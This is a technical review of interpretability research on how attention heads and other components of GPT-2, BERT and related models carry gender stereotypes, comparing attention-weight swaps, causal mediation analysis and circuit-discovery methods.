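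Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" gives 0.3 of its attention to "she" and 0.1 to "him". The bias is (0.1 − 0.3)/√0.10, or −0.63. If "nurse" gives 0.3 to "he" and 0.1 to "her" after the swap, the second bias is +0.63 and the product of the two biases is −0.40. This head follows the sentence's subject whatever its gender. If "nurse" instead gives 0.2 to "her" and 0.15 to "he" after the swap, the second bias is −0.20 and the product is +0.13, so the head counts as biased.

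The query and key matrices raised the share of biased heads the most. The value matrix led to fewer biased heads, and the average score for the averaged attention was negative. Li, Peng and colleagues conclude that the query and key matrices introduce much more gender bias than other parts of BERT. This seems to be evidence that the stereotype enters through which tokens the heads attend to.

Their method does not support that reading. It scores a set of vectors by feeding them into a separate attention calculation whose query, key and value matrices are identity matrices, which leave the vectors unchanged. When applied to BERT's query vectors, this calculation compares queries with other queries, while BERT compares queries with keys. A high score means that the query at "nurse" is consistently more similar to the queries at one gender's pronouns than to those at the other's. BERT's own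 attention weights may not show the same preference.

The low score for the values is equally weak evidence against copying. A head multiplies the value at "nurse" by the output matrix, and the result can make the model more likely to predict "she" even if the value at "nurse" does not resemble the value at "she".

The formula also does not use the occupation's stereotypical gender. A head that favoured female pronouns for nurses and farmers alike would count as biased in both cases. Finally, the study measured similarities between internal vectors, not BERT's predictions, so its scores cannot show that a biased head makes any pronoun or interpretation more likely.

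### Attention and causal influence

Researchers were already disputing in 2019 whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explained a prediction, words with more attention should matter more by other measures, and moving attention to different words should change the prediction. They tested both conditions mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention step before the output.

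Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match each word's influence on the prediction, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. They ranked words by attention and by how sensitive the prediction was to each word, then measured the agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but a very different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", gave practically the same prediction.

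Part of their explanation is that a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each word. Agreement was much higher, about 0.65 for the same movie reviews, in a simple model without this mixing. Transformers also mix information. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, the vector at "farmer" can contain information about the nurse after the first layer, so a head that attends to "farmer" may be retrieving information about both people.

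Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on rankings but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false, particularly when the output is a single yes-or-no score that many combinations of words can produce. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention either. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on all words scored 0.960, and one with learned attention scored 0.964.

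Wiegreffe and Pinter also used attention weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word separately. When detecting diabetes in hospital records, this model scored 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words are useful, although this does not establish how much each word contributed to a particular prediction.

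In the push formula, a large weight has no effect if c is zero, and a small weight can matter if c is large, so both sides are partly right. Clark and colleagues found a likely example of the first case in BERT. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to a marker that separates passages of text, yet changing the attention to this marker hardly affects the output. They suggest that heads attend to the marker when their usual function doesn't apply.

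*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an example closer to the second case, in a transformer trained on a number theory problem. Activation patching had the largest effect at the input position for the prime 31, although that position received almost no attention. The position for 11 was among the two that received the most attention, but not among the ten with the largest effects. Patching a position also changes what the MLP layers do there, so a large effect need not come from the heads whose attention the map shows.

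The value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task, according to a 2022 overview by Bibal and colleagues, as summarised in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). The two gender tasks fit this view. For a pronoun swap after two nouns in a GPT-type model, an attention map records the quantity that matters, but for the choice of pronoun after "The nurse said that", it does not show the copying.

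Researchers can still use attention maps to decide where to intervene. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses the activations of attention heads for this purpose. It compares them for correct and incorrect pairings of pronouns and occupations, finds by far the largest differences in layers 0 and 8, and proposes heads there as "promising intervention points". Vig had found head 5-10 by eye. Within a year, Vig and colleagues swapped the attention weights of every head in GPT-2 small, and 5-10 was among the three with the highest indirect effects on WinoBias.

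## Experiments that swap attention weights

In 2020, Vig and colleagues tested whether redirecting a head's attention changes how a model interprets a pronoun. They swapped attention weights between two sentences, kept the original value vectors, and measured the effect on the model's answer. Most of their results come from five sizes of GPT-2, from the compressed 6-layer distil version to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. These models are very small by current standards, but the study is still the main direct test of how where a head attends affects the answer.

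### Three effects of changing "she" to "he"

For the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the bias ratio y is the probability of the continuation "was screaming", which implies that the pronoun refers to the farmer, divided by the probability of "was caring", which implies that it refers to the nurse. If the model matches pronouns to gender stereotypes, changing "she" to "he" should raise y, because farmers are stereotypically male and nurses stereotypically female.

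Vig and colleagues ran the model on the "he" and "she" versions of the sentence and recorded each head's attention weights from the pronoun to every word. They then ran the "she" sentence again with the weights from the "he" sentence, so the head mixed the values of the "she" sentence in the proportions of the "he" sentence. They only needed to swap the pronoun's weights, because everything before the pronoun is the same in both runs.

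Write y(text, weights) for the ratio when the text contains one pronoun and the attention weights come from the sentence with the other. The three effects are:

total effect = y(he, he) / y(she, she) − 1

indirect effect = y(she, he) / y(she, she) − 1

direct effect = y(he, she) / y(she, she) − 1

With invented numbers:

| Pronoun in the text | Source of the weights | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
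| she | she | 0.50 | (starting point) |
| he | he | 0.70 | Total: 0.40 |
| she | he | 0.62 | Indirect: 0.24 |
| he | she | 0.58 | Direct: 0.16 |

In this example, moving attention accounts for 0.24 of the total effect of 0.40. The total effect measures only a preference that depends on the pronoun, so it would be zero for a model that preferred "was caring" equally whatever the pronoun.

A reviewer in the published NeurIPS reviews (2020) objected that mediation analysis depends on unstated assumptions, such as the absence of hidden factors that influence both the mediator and the outcome. This is a serious problem in medicine, where a patient either takes a drug or doesn't, but it matters little here because researchers can run a model on both versions of the same sentence with any attention weights they like.

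### Total effects by model size

For their main results, Vig and colleagues filtered the WinoBias and Winogender sentences separately for each model. They removed every sentence with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the lowest total effects. The table shows the average total effects before and after filtering. The WinoBias figures are from the development half.

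| Model | WinoBias, filtered | WinoBias, all 160 | Winogender, filtered | Winogender, all 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.066 | – | 0.045 | – |
| GPT-2 distil | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.249 | 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.020 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.774 | 0.474 | 0.322 | 0.128 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.751 | 0.427 | 0.364 | 0.173 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.049 | 0.660 | 0.342 | 0.168 |

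An effect of 0.25 means that changing the pronoun raises the ratio y by 25%, and an effect of 1.05 means it roughly doubles y. The underlying change in probabilities is larger because Vig and colleagues score a continuation by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For two continuations of two tokens each, y is therefore the square root of the ordinary probability ratio, and a 25% rise in y means a 56% rise in the odds of "was screaming" against "was caring".

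The filter matters most for the smaller models. For GPT-2 small, it kept 87 of the 160 WinoBias sentences, which implies that about 116 had a positive total effect. In the rest, more than a quarter of the total, changing the pronoun moved the model against the stereotype or not at all. Without the filter, the average effect falls by more than half in GPT-2 small and almost disappears in distil.

Filtering also complicates the comparison with the untrained model. Keeping only sentences with positive effects gives a positive average even if a model has no consistent preference, so if Vig and colleagues filtered the untrained model the same way, its 0.066 may just reflect the selection. The unfiltered averages are better evidence that the stereotype exists, and they are clearly above zero in GPT-2 medium and larger models.

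The trend with size is fairly robust and also appears in the test half of WinoBias, where the filtered effect is 0.225 for GPT-2 small and 0.754 for XL. The size of the difference depends on the measure. On the development half, the effect in XL is 4.2 times that in GPT-2 small when calculated from the bias ratio, but only 1.1 to 2.6 times with three alternative measures that Vig and colleagues tried.

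The effects track the real gender balance of occupations only weakly. For each sentence, Vig and colleagues compared the logarithm of the total effect with how far apart the two occupations' gender balances are in US labour statistics. The correlations range from 0.17 to 0.26 across models, so differences in the statistics account for only about 3–7% of the variation in effect size. Vig and colleagues suggest that the small number of sentences or their complexity may be responsible. Labour statistics may also be a poor guide to how often a model's training text links an occupation to women. Whatever the reason, the evidence that GPT-2 leans toward the stereotype on average is much better than the evidence that it leans further for more strongly gendered occupations.

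### A few heads in the middle layers

Vig and colleagues swapped the weights of one head at a time in GPT-2 small and found that a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the rest. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), the conference version of the study, ranks head 5-8 (layer 5, head 8) first, followed by 5-10 and 4-6. The ten strongest heads are all in layers 4 to 7, counting from 0, and four are in layer 5. A model with random weights did not show this pattern, so the pattern comes from training. The strongest heads also overlapped considerably between sets of sentences, so they are less likely to be an accident of one small sample.

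To find out how many heads are needed to match the effect of swapping all 144, Vig and colleagues built up a group one head at a time, always adding the head that most increased the group's indirect effect. Ten heads were enough, and the first six added were in layers 4 and 5. Later experiments that replace a head's whole output also point to heads in late layers.

Many of the other 134 heads reduce the indirect effect when their weights are swapped, and the procedure selects these heads last. Swapping ten heads that increase the indirect effect can therefore have as large an effect as swapping all the heads, because the increases and reductions from the remaining heads partly cancel out.

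The share of heads needed on WinoBias is similar in other model sizes: 6% in distil, 8% in medium and 6% in large. Because larger models have more heads, these shares amount to about 4 heads in distil, about 30 in medium and more than 40 in large. The effect is concentrated in every model, but examining each of these heads would take far more work in the larger ones.

The heads also seem to act mostly independently. The sum of the effects of swapping each head alone differs from the effect of swapping all heads together by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on model size. If many heads were redundant, swapping one alone would have little effect, and the sum would be much smaller than the combined effect. Some redundancy is still possible, because heads that reinforce each other could offset it in the sum.

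### What the three strongest heads attend to

In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, the three heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small attend to different places:

- Head 5-10 attends to the stereotypical candidate, which is the nurse after "she" and the farmer after "he".
- Head 5-8 attends to the words just after the stereotypical candidate.
- Head 4-6 attends to the anti-stereotypical candidate.

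Across the ten WinoBias sentences with the largest total effects, attention roughly follows the same pattern.

Vig had picked out head 5-10 by eye, but a preference for the noun nearer to "she" could have explained the attention map in that example. The larger set of sentences makes this explanation less likely. WinoBias puts the stereotypically female occupation first in some sentences, as with the nurse and the farmer, and second in others, such as "The driver transported the housekeeper to the job because she". A head that followed only distance would strengthen the stereotypical reading in one kind of sentence and weaken it in the other. Unlike the attention map, the weight swap also shows that the shift in attention changes the model's interpretation.

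Head 5-8 has the largest indirect effect of all, but a map of attention to only the two occupations would miss it because the head attends to the word after an occupation. In GPT-2, that word can contain information about the occupation because an earlier head can copy it there. For head 5-8 to attend from "she" to the word after "nurse", the key at that word might need to include the stereotypical gender of "nurse", so the head's selection would depend on earlier copying. Alternatively, an earlier head could locate "nurse" and pass its position to the query at the pronoun. Swapping the attention weights of head 5-8 captures the effect of its selection but cannot show which of these processes produced the selection.

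Head 4-6 has a positive indirect effect, even though it attends to the farmer after "she", which seems to go against the stereotype. Giving it the weights from the "he" sentence moves its attention from the farmer to the nurse, and this makes "was screaming", the farmer's continuation, more likely. Attention from this head must therefore make the continuation about the person it attends to less likely. In the push formula, the contribution c of each noun favours the other person.

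A weight swap gives some information about copying, because the sign of its effect shows which word's contribution favours which interpretation. It does not show whether the difference between the contributions is a stereotype.

The top three heads in the other models have similar roles:

| Model | Layers | Attend to the stereotypical candidate or the words after it | Attend to the anti-stereotypical candidate or the words after it |
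|---|---|---|---|
| Distil | 6 | 3-1 | 2-6 |
| Small | 12 | 5-10, 5-8 | 4-6 |
| Medium | 24 | 10-12, 10-9, 6-15 | – |
| Large | 36 | 16-5, 15-6 | 16-19 |
| XL | 48 | 16-5, 17-10 | 16-24 |

The third head in distil, 3-6, spreads its attention fairly evenly. In XL, the largest model, the three strongest heads attend mainly to words that follow an occupation rather than to the occupation itself. These descriptions are based on one sentence per model (ten for GPT-2 small) and are much less certain than the measured effects.

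### How much of the effect passes through attention weights

When Vig and colleagues swapped the weights of all heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model size except distil. The two effects roughly add up to the total, so in the four larger models more than half of it passes through attention weights. This is the study's strongest evidence that a stereotype can enter through selection. The nouns have no lexical gender, and the causal mask keeps their vectors the same in both sentences, so the shift in attention must come from matching the pronoun to the occupations' stereotypical gender.

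A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that for single heads in GPT-2 small, the direct effects were much larger than the indirect effects. This is expected, because the direct effect of one head includes everything that passes through the other 143 heads. It does not conflict with the opposite result for all heads together.

The direct effect that remains after swapping every head is harder to interpret because it could come from the pronoun's own vector but may also include some selection. Vig and colleagues describe their intervention as swapping the attention from the pronoun. If they left the weights at the next word, "was", unswapped, any selection between the nouns at that position would count as part of the direct effect, and the study would understate the role of selection.

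The experiment cannot measure how much copying from the nouns contributes to the bias, because the nouns' values are the same in both sentences. A large indirect effect therefore shows only that selection matters more than the remaining routes when the pronoun changes. It does not show that selection matters more than copying for gender bias in general.

Vig and colleagues also did not swap attention weights in sentences with lexically gendered nouns, such as "The woman examined the man for injuries because she", so they could not establish whether head 5-10 is specific to stereotypes or matches pronouns to any noun with a gender association. In the second case, the head would be harder to remove without damaging the model's grammar.

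Two NeurIPS reviewers criticised the study's narrow scope, and one suggested that its conclusions might not generalise because the sample was small and the sentences were simplified. That reviewer proposed examples such as "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home", where verbs and activities may also carry stereotypes. WinoBias sentences vary in their verbs, but Vig and colleagues changed only the pronoun, so they did not isolate the verbs' effect.

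### Gender information in the noun's own vector

For pronoun prediction, Vig and colleagues replaced "neurons" rather than attention weights. They used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and replaced neurons at the position of the profession. By "neuron" they mean a single number in the word's vector at a given layer, so these experiments act on the residual stream. They took the replacement values from the same prompt with "man" in place of "nurse", or "woman" in place of a stereotypically male profession.

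The indirect effects were largest in the initial word vectors and the first layer, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, replacing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them, and 57% of the neurons in that group were in the word vectors or the first layer. Much of the gender information that affects the pronoun is therefore available at the noun before the middle-layer heads act on it.

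This result is compatible with both selection and copying, because changing the noun's vector alters both the keys and the values of every head that later reads it, and the neuron experiment does not separate the two effects. But with only one person in the prompt, selection alone cannot push the model toward a gendered pronoun, so some component must copy gender information from the noun. The weight swap on WinoBias and the neuron replacement on Professions therefore test different stages, so the first can implicate middle layers and the second early layers without contradiction.

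The total effects on Professions are far larger, at 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for XL, but they are not comparable with the WinoBias figures because changing "nurse" to "man" adds lexical gender. In GPT-2 small, the effect averages 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female professions are more strongly stereotyped. Across models, the logarithm of the effect correlates at 0.35 to 0.45 with crowdworkers' gender ratings of the professions, a moderate correlation but higher than the one for WinoBias.

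Neurons also seem to behave differently from heads when combined. In GPT-2 small, the effects of replacing each neuron alone add up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for replacing them all together. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work synergistically. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because proportional changes multiply. Many small increases that sum to 4.0 would compound to a factor of about e⁴, or 55, compared with a measured factor of 113. In XL, the same calculation gives 18 compared with a measured 226, so compounding explains less of the gap there. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts.

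### Other architectures

Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, gave results similar to GPT-2's. A few heads produced most of the indirect effect, and the direct and indirect effects again roughly added up to the total effect.

Masked models such as BERT gave mixed results. They predict a hidden word from the text on both sides, so there is no single obvious way to calculate the probability of "was caring" after a prompt. Vig and colleagues tried six scoring methods, which differ in how many words they hide and whether they include BERT's special boundary markers. The total effect in the large version of BERT ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 across these methods. The model's indirect effects were concentrated in a few heads under one method and spread out under another.

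Larger versions generally had larger total effects, as in GPT-2. RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, was an exception under one scoring method, with an effect of 0.81 for the base version and 0.40 for the large version. Comparisons between architectures are even less reliable. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that these effects have no absolute scale, so researchers can use them to rank components but not to decide whether BERT is more biased than GPT-2.

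Vig and colleagues suspect that masked models differ because of the scoring. In these models, the nouns' vectors can also change with the pronoun, so swapping attention weights no longer isolates everything that happens to the nouns.

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues found a clear example of such a change in ALBERT, a relative of BERT (*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, 2023). They used pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available", with the pronoun hidden. The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George, and gender plays no part. Swapping the vector at that word between the two sentences had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. From layer 9 on, swapping the vectors at the two names also changed the answer. Information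 from the end of the sentence had therefore reached the names, which is impossible in GPT-2.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

No one appears to have published a replication of the weight swap on WinoBias in a newer, larger language model. In the closest follow-up, *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) still used GPT-2 small and BERT. They compared the original models with versions they had trained further to reduce gender bias or to detect toxic comments.

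The location of the strongest heads varied. The top three in the original GPT-2 small were in layer 0, not in layers 4 and 5. After training on text with the gendered words swapped, a common way to reduce bias, the top heads were in layers 1 and 5 and included head 5-10. This head's attention still depended on gender after that training, with about 0.5 going to the end of "housekeeper" after "she" and about 0.2 after "he". After training on toxic comments, the top heads were in layer 10.

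The two studies disagree about the original model even though both used GPT-2 small and WinoBias, possibly because their bias ratios differ. In their WinoBias example, Jeoung and Diesner divide the probability of the stereotypical continuation by that of the anti-stereotypical one, the reverse of the ratio that Vig and colleagues use. If they calculated their results this way, heads that support the stereotype would have negative indirect effects, and a ranking from highest to lowest would put heads that oppose it at the top. Their total effects for professions also look inconsistent. They report 2.9 overall, but 4.0 for male professions and 30.2 for female ones, and an overall average should normally lie between the two. Their study is therefore weak evidence against the location that Vig and colleagues found.

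More recent work on attention and gender bias uses other methods. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) scores each head by whether it attends more to stereotypical or anti-stereotypical words. In models such as Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, attention leaned toward stereotypical words when the model gave a stereotypical answer and toward anti-stereotypical words when it gave an anti-stereotypical one. The heads with the clearest preferences clustered around layer 8 and in layers 14 to 17. These results are consistent with selection still carrying stereotypes in newer models, but recording attention does not establish that it caused the answers.

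*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) uses WinoBias to rank the attention heads in four small models, which have 72 or 144 heads each, and sets the outputs of the selected heads to zero. This removes the information the heads copy as well as the effect of where they attend. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses activation patching to find two heads in layer 23 that attend to a pronoun's possible antecedents, but it studies singular and plural, not gender.

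## Experiments that replace whole head outputs

In "The nurse said that", the model predicts "he" or "she" at the word "that", which carries no gender information, so attention heads must copy it there from earlier words. Swapping only the attention weights would miss what those heads copy. Several studies of pronoun prediction replace a head's entire output.

The architecture makes this argument exact. Suppose a researcher runs the nurse prompt and overwrites the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at "that" with their values from "The man said that". If both prompts have the same number of tokens, the token and position vectors at "that" are the same in both, so the first MLP layer receives the same input as in the man run and computes the same output. The same holds in every later layer, and the model ends with exactly the prediction it makes for "man". The heads at the last word therefore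 jointly account for the whole total effect. This is not guaranteed in pronoun resolution, because "she" itself brings gender to the prediction position.

### Three searches in GPT-2 small

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) looked for which of the 144 heads contribute to gender bias. They made 5,083 sentences by filling the 17 templates of the Professions set with 299 professions. Each sentence has a counterpart in which "man" replaces a stereotypically female profession or "woman" replaces a stereotypically male one. They chose these words to change the predicted pronoun as much as possible, which makes important heads easier to spot. Vig and colleagues had used only 169 professions after excluding words like "actress", so the longer list may include some professions that are gendered by definition.

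Chintam and colleagues searched with three methods, and in each they intervened at the last position of the sentence.

The simplest method is causal mediation analysis. The researchers measured the indirect effect of each head's whole output on the bias ratio and averaged it over the sentences. They kept the ten heads with the largest averages because the effect fell off quickly after the tenth.

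Ranking heads one at a time assumes that each head's importance does not depend on the others. Vig and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding heads to their groups greedily, which requires testing all the remaining heads again at every step. Choosing a group of ten this way takes 1,395 tests, compared with 144 for a simple ranking and more than 700 trillion for testing every possible group of ten.

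For the second search they used ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It tests the connections between components instead of the components themselves:

1. Treat the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output.
2. Start at the model's output. For each edge leading into it, replace what passes along that edge with the value from the counterfactual sentence.
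3. If performance changes by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Move back to the earlier components and repeat until no edges remain to test.

Chintam and colleagues measured performance as the difference in probability between the stereotypical pronoun and the other one, and set ACDC's threshold at 0.01. ACDC has worked well on at least one known circuit. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC can miss redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough on its own, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the second can replace it, and then keeps the second. A head missing from an ACDC circuit may therefore still carry gender information.

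The third method, DiffMask+, is their own. It turns the choice of heads into an optimisation problem by giving each head i a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, which mixes the head's two outputs:

new outputᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) · (output in the nurse run) + mᵢ · (output in the man run)

Gradient descent then adjusts all 144 numbers at once to make the following quantity small:

p(she) / p(he) + λ · (expected number of nonzero m's − 10) + β · KL

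The first term favours masks that make "he" more likely than "she" after "The nurse said that". The second pushes the number of affected heads towards ten, with a weight λ that adjusts during training. The third penalises side effects, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities for all possible next words have changed. After 200 passes through the data, Chintam and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest expected values of m.

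All three methods selected the same five heads among their top ten, far more than the average of about 0.05 that three random sets of ten would share. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the three searches use the same sentences and counterfactuals, so anything misleading in the swap from "nurse" to "man" would affect them all. Only DiffMask+ selected four of its ten heads. Chintam and colleagues suggest that this is due to its penalty on side effects, which the other two methods lack.

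### What a large effect leaves open

Because replacing a head's output combines selection and copying, very different heads can have the same effect, as these three invented heads show. Each push is towards "she", and a negative push is towards "he":

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "nurse" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight on "man" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Contribution c of "nurse" | +1.8 | 0 | +1.5 |
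| Contribution c of "man" | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Push in the nurse sentence | +0.9 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Push in the man sentence | −1.5 | −2.4 | −2.25 |
| Change in push | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Part due to selection | 0 | 0 | +0.98 |
| Part due to copying | −2.4 | −2.4 | −0.45 |
| Part due to interaction | 0 | 0 | −2.93 |

Replacing the whole output would rank the three heads equally, even though only head A passes on much of the stereotype. Head B copies no gender information from "nurse" and ranks highly only because it responds to the lexical gender of "man". Head C would copy the stereotype if it attended to "nurse", but it barely attends to that word.

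If the model prefers "she" after "nurse", the push formula already implies that at least one head copies gender information from the noun. The searches by Chintam and colleagues roughly locate the heads that respond to the swap, but they don't measure how much of each head's effect comes from copying.

### Late layers on Professions, middle layers on WinoBias

Most of the heads that Chintam and colleagues found are in the last four of the model's 12 layers. When Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights on WinoBias in the same model, their ten strongest heads were all in layers 4 to 7.

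Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since WinoBias tests pronoun resolution and Professions tests pronoun prediction. They conclude that the dataset influences which components a search finds. Consistent with this, when they fine-tuned the heads found on Professions, the model's bias on WinoBias barely changed. They also suggest that heads for pronoun prediction may be in late layers because they extract information that early MLP layers have already added at the noun, as in Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall.

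The studies differ in their interventions as well as their data. Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues replaced whole outputs. Head A in the table gives "nurse" and "man" the same weight, so swapping its weights would have no effect, even though it copies the stereotype strongly. Finding out whether the task or the intervention matters more would require replacing whole outputs on WinoBias or swapping weights on Professions, and Chintam and colleagues did neither.

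The studies also favour different layers because they measure the answer at different points. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, both continuations begin with "was", so a change in attention at "she" can affect the choice between them only through heads in later layers. Layer 11 is the last layer in GPT-2 small, so swapping attention weights there has no effect on such a sentence, whatever the head does. A change in layer 10 can act only through the heads of layer 11, while a change in an early or middle layer can act through many more heads.

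In "The nurse said that", the model predicts the pronoun at "that", where Chintam and colleagues intervened. Even a head in layer 11 can therefore affect the prediction by writing directly to the final residual stream. However, their intervention does not undo the effect of a head that moves gender information from "nurse" to "said", because it replaces the head's output only at "that".

The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and neither identifies a single layer where gender bias enters GPT-2 small. In search models that match queries to documents, however, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) found that the gender signal starts in the input embeddings and passes through a small set of late-layer heads (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*).

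### From a name to a pronoun through "is"

Middle and late heads can form a single route, as in a circuit for predicting pronouns from names. Mathwin and Corlouer (2023), in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, a weekend hackathon project, studied prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". They used ACDC, with prompts like "That person is a really great friend, isn't" as the counterfactual. Their circuit reached about 65% of the full model's performance with about 5% of the model's combinations of head and position. One hackathon judge thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, because most words in the sentence probably don't matter for the task.

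Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same 100 examples and published the resulting graph. This is a reconstruction more than an independent replication, since it uses the same algorithm and sentences. Their graph is also more detailed than a search over whole outputs. It treats each head's query, key and value as separate nodes, and it distinguishes several positions: the name, "is", "person", and the two tokens that make up "isn't". For "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", the gender information takes this route:

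1. At "Sarah", head 0-4 (layer 0, head 4) and the first MLP layer process the name. MLP layers 3 and 5 are also important at this position.
2. At "is", heads 4-3 and 6-0 attend back to "Sarah" and write what they copy into the residual stream at "is". MLP layer 7 then processes it.
3. At the end of "isn't", heads 9-7 and 10-9 attend to "is" and write information that favours "she". MLP layers 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output.

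Mathwin and Corlouer checked this account against the model's attention in ordinary runs. Head 0-4 attended from the name to itself, heads 4-3 and 6-0 attended to the name, and heads 9-7 and 10-9 attended to "is". The researchers also used path patching, which replaces only the information traveling along one chosen route, and found further support for the route through "is".

Heads 9-7 and 10-9 are in the last four layers and act at the last position, so a search like the one by Chintam and colleagues could find them. Heads 4-3 and 6-0 are in the same range of layers as the strongest heads on WinoBias. They act at "is", so an intervention at the last position would miss their contribution.

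The link between the two pairs of heads is an example of value composition, in which a later head computes its value from something an earlier head wrote. If M stands for a head's value matrix followed by its output matrix, and x for the vector at "Sarah", the information that arrives at the end of the prompt is approximately

a(end → is) · a(is → Sarah) · M(late) · M(early) · x

The two attention weights, a, only scale the result. The formula leaves out MLP layer 7, which transforms the vector at "is" between the two steps.

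This route is good evidence for copying because "is" is the same word whether the sentence is about Sarah or Dave, so a head that attends to "is" can read gender there only if an earlier head has copied it there. A search limited to heads that attend to gendered words would miss heads 9-7 and 10-9. Conmy and colleagues note that simpler tools such as saliency maps, which score how strongly each input word affects the output, could not have revealed the importance of MLP layer 7 at "is".

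Information written at "is" still affects how much the last position attends to it, because the circuit also includes a connection from "is" into the keys used by attention from that position. A judge of the project found this connection surprising. The information could be gender, but it could also be a signal that "is" belongs to a clause about a named person.

Replacing "Dave" with "That person" removes both the male gender and the name itself, so the experiment cannot show which of the two a head responds to. The judge suspected that a large part of the circuit recognises that a name has appeared and that a pronoun should follow, and that only some of it looks up the gender. The judge recommended replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" instead, which would have changed the gender but kept a name in the sentence. Conmy and colleagues found across several tasks that methods for finding circuits are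 very sensitive to the choice of counterfactual. There is therefore stronger evidence that information passes through "is" than that each head on the route carries gender.

Names also differ from occupations. "Sarah" has a conventional gender, so "she" is normally correct, whereas "nurse" has only a stereotypical one. The circuit shows that GPT-2 small can copy gender in two steps through a neutral word, but not whether it does so in "The nurse said that", where the noun is much closer to the pronoun.

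### Occupations and names in the same search

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds of prompt among twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. In the occupation task, the model continues "The photographer wished that", and the counterfactual replaces "photographer" with "man". In the name task, it continues "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", and the counterfactual replaces "Ronald" with "Amy". The name task uses the kind of baseline the hackathon judge had asked for.

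Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks the heads without counterfactuals. Using 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, it calculates how small changes in the model's weights would affect performance. Within each layer, it identifies patterns in these gradients that recur across examples. A head scores highly if much of the recurring pattern falls in its weights and the layer's gradients point in a consistent direction. For heads, the method examines only the value and output matrices, so the ranking reflects what information a head copies, not which tokens it attends to.

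Zhang and colleagues then tested the rankings by replacing the outputs of the top heads with their values from the counterfactual prompts. On the occupation task, the top ten heads from Spectral Circuit Analysis removed more of the effect than the top ten from three established methods, which use gradients to estimate the results of patching and, unlike Spectral Circuit Analysis, require counterfactuals. On the name task, the two stronger established methods did better, needing about 5 to 15 heads to remove some 80% of the effect, compared with about 20 to 40 for Spectral Circuit Analysis. In either case, the effect depends on a modest share of the model's 144 heads.

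They report that GPT-2 small has no dedicated circuit for pronouns. The most important components for the gender tasks also help with other tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, comparing numbers or recalling countries. To test this, they restricted the residual stream to the directions that a set of components uses and measured the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Restricting it to the directions used by two components specialised in subject–verb agreement raised the difference by 2.20 on the occupation task and 0.95 on the name task, compared with 0.53 to 0.80 on the three agreement tasks.

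An overlap between agreement and pronouns is plausible, since both require information about the subject to reach a later word. Elhage and colleagues had already seen heads that copy a mixture of gender and plurality. But the raw figures exaggerate the contrast, because the occupation task shows larger changes in general. A random set of 22 components shifted it by −1.63 but shifted no other task by more than 0.78 in either direction.

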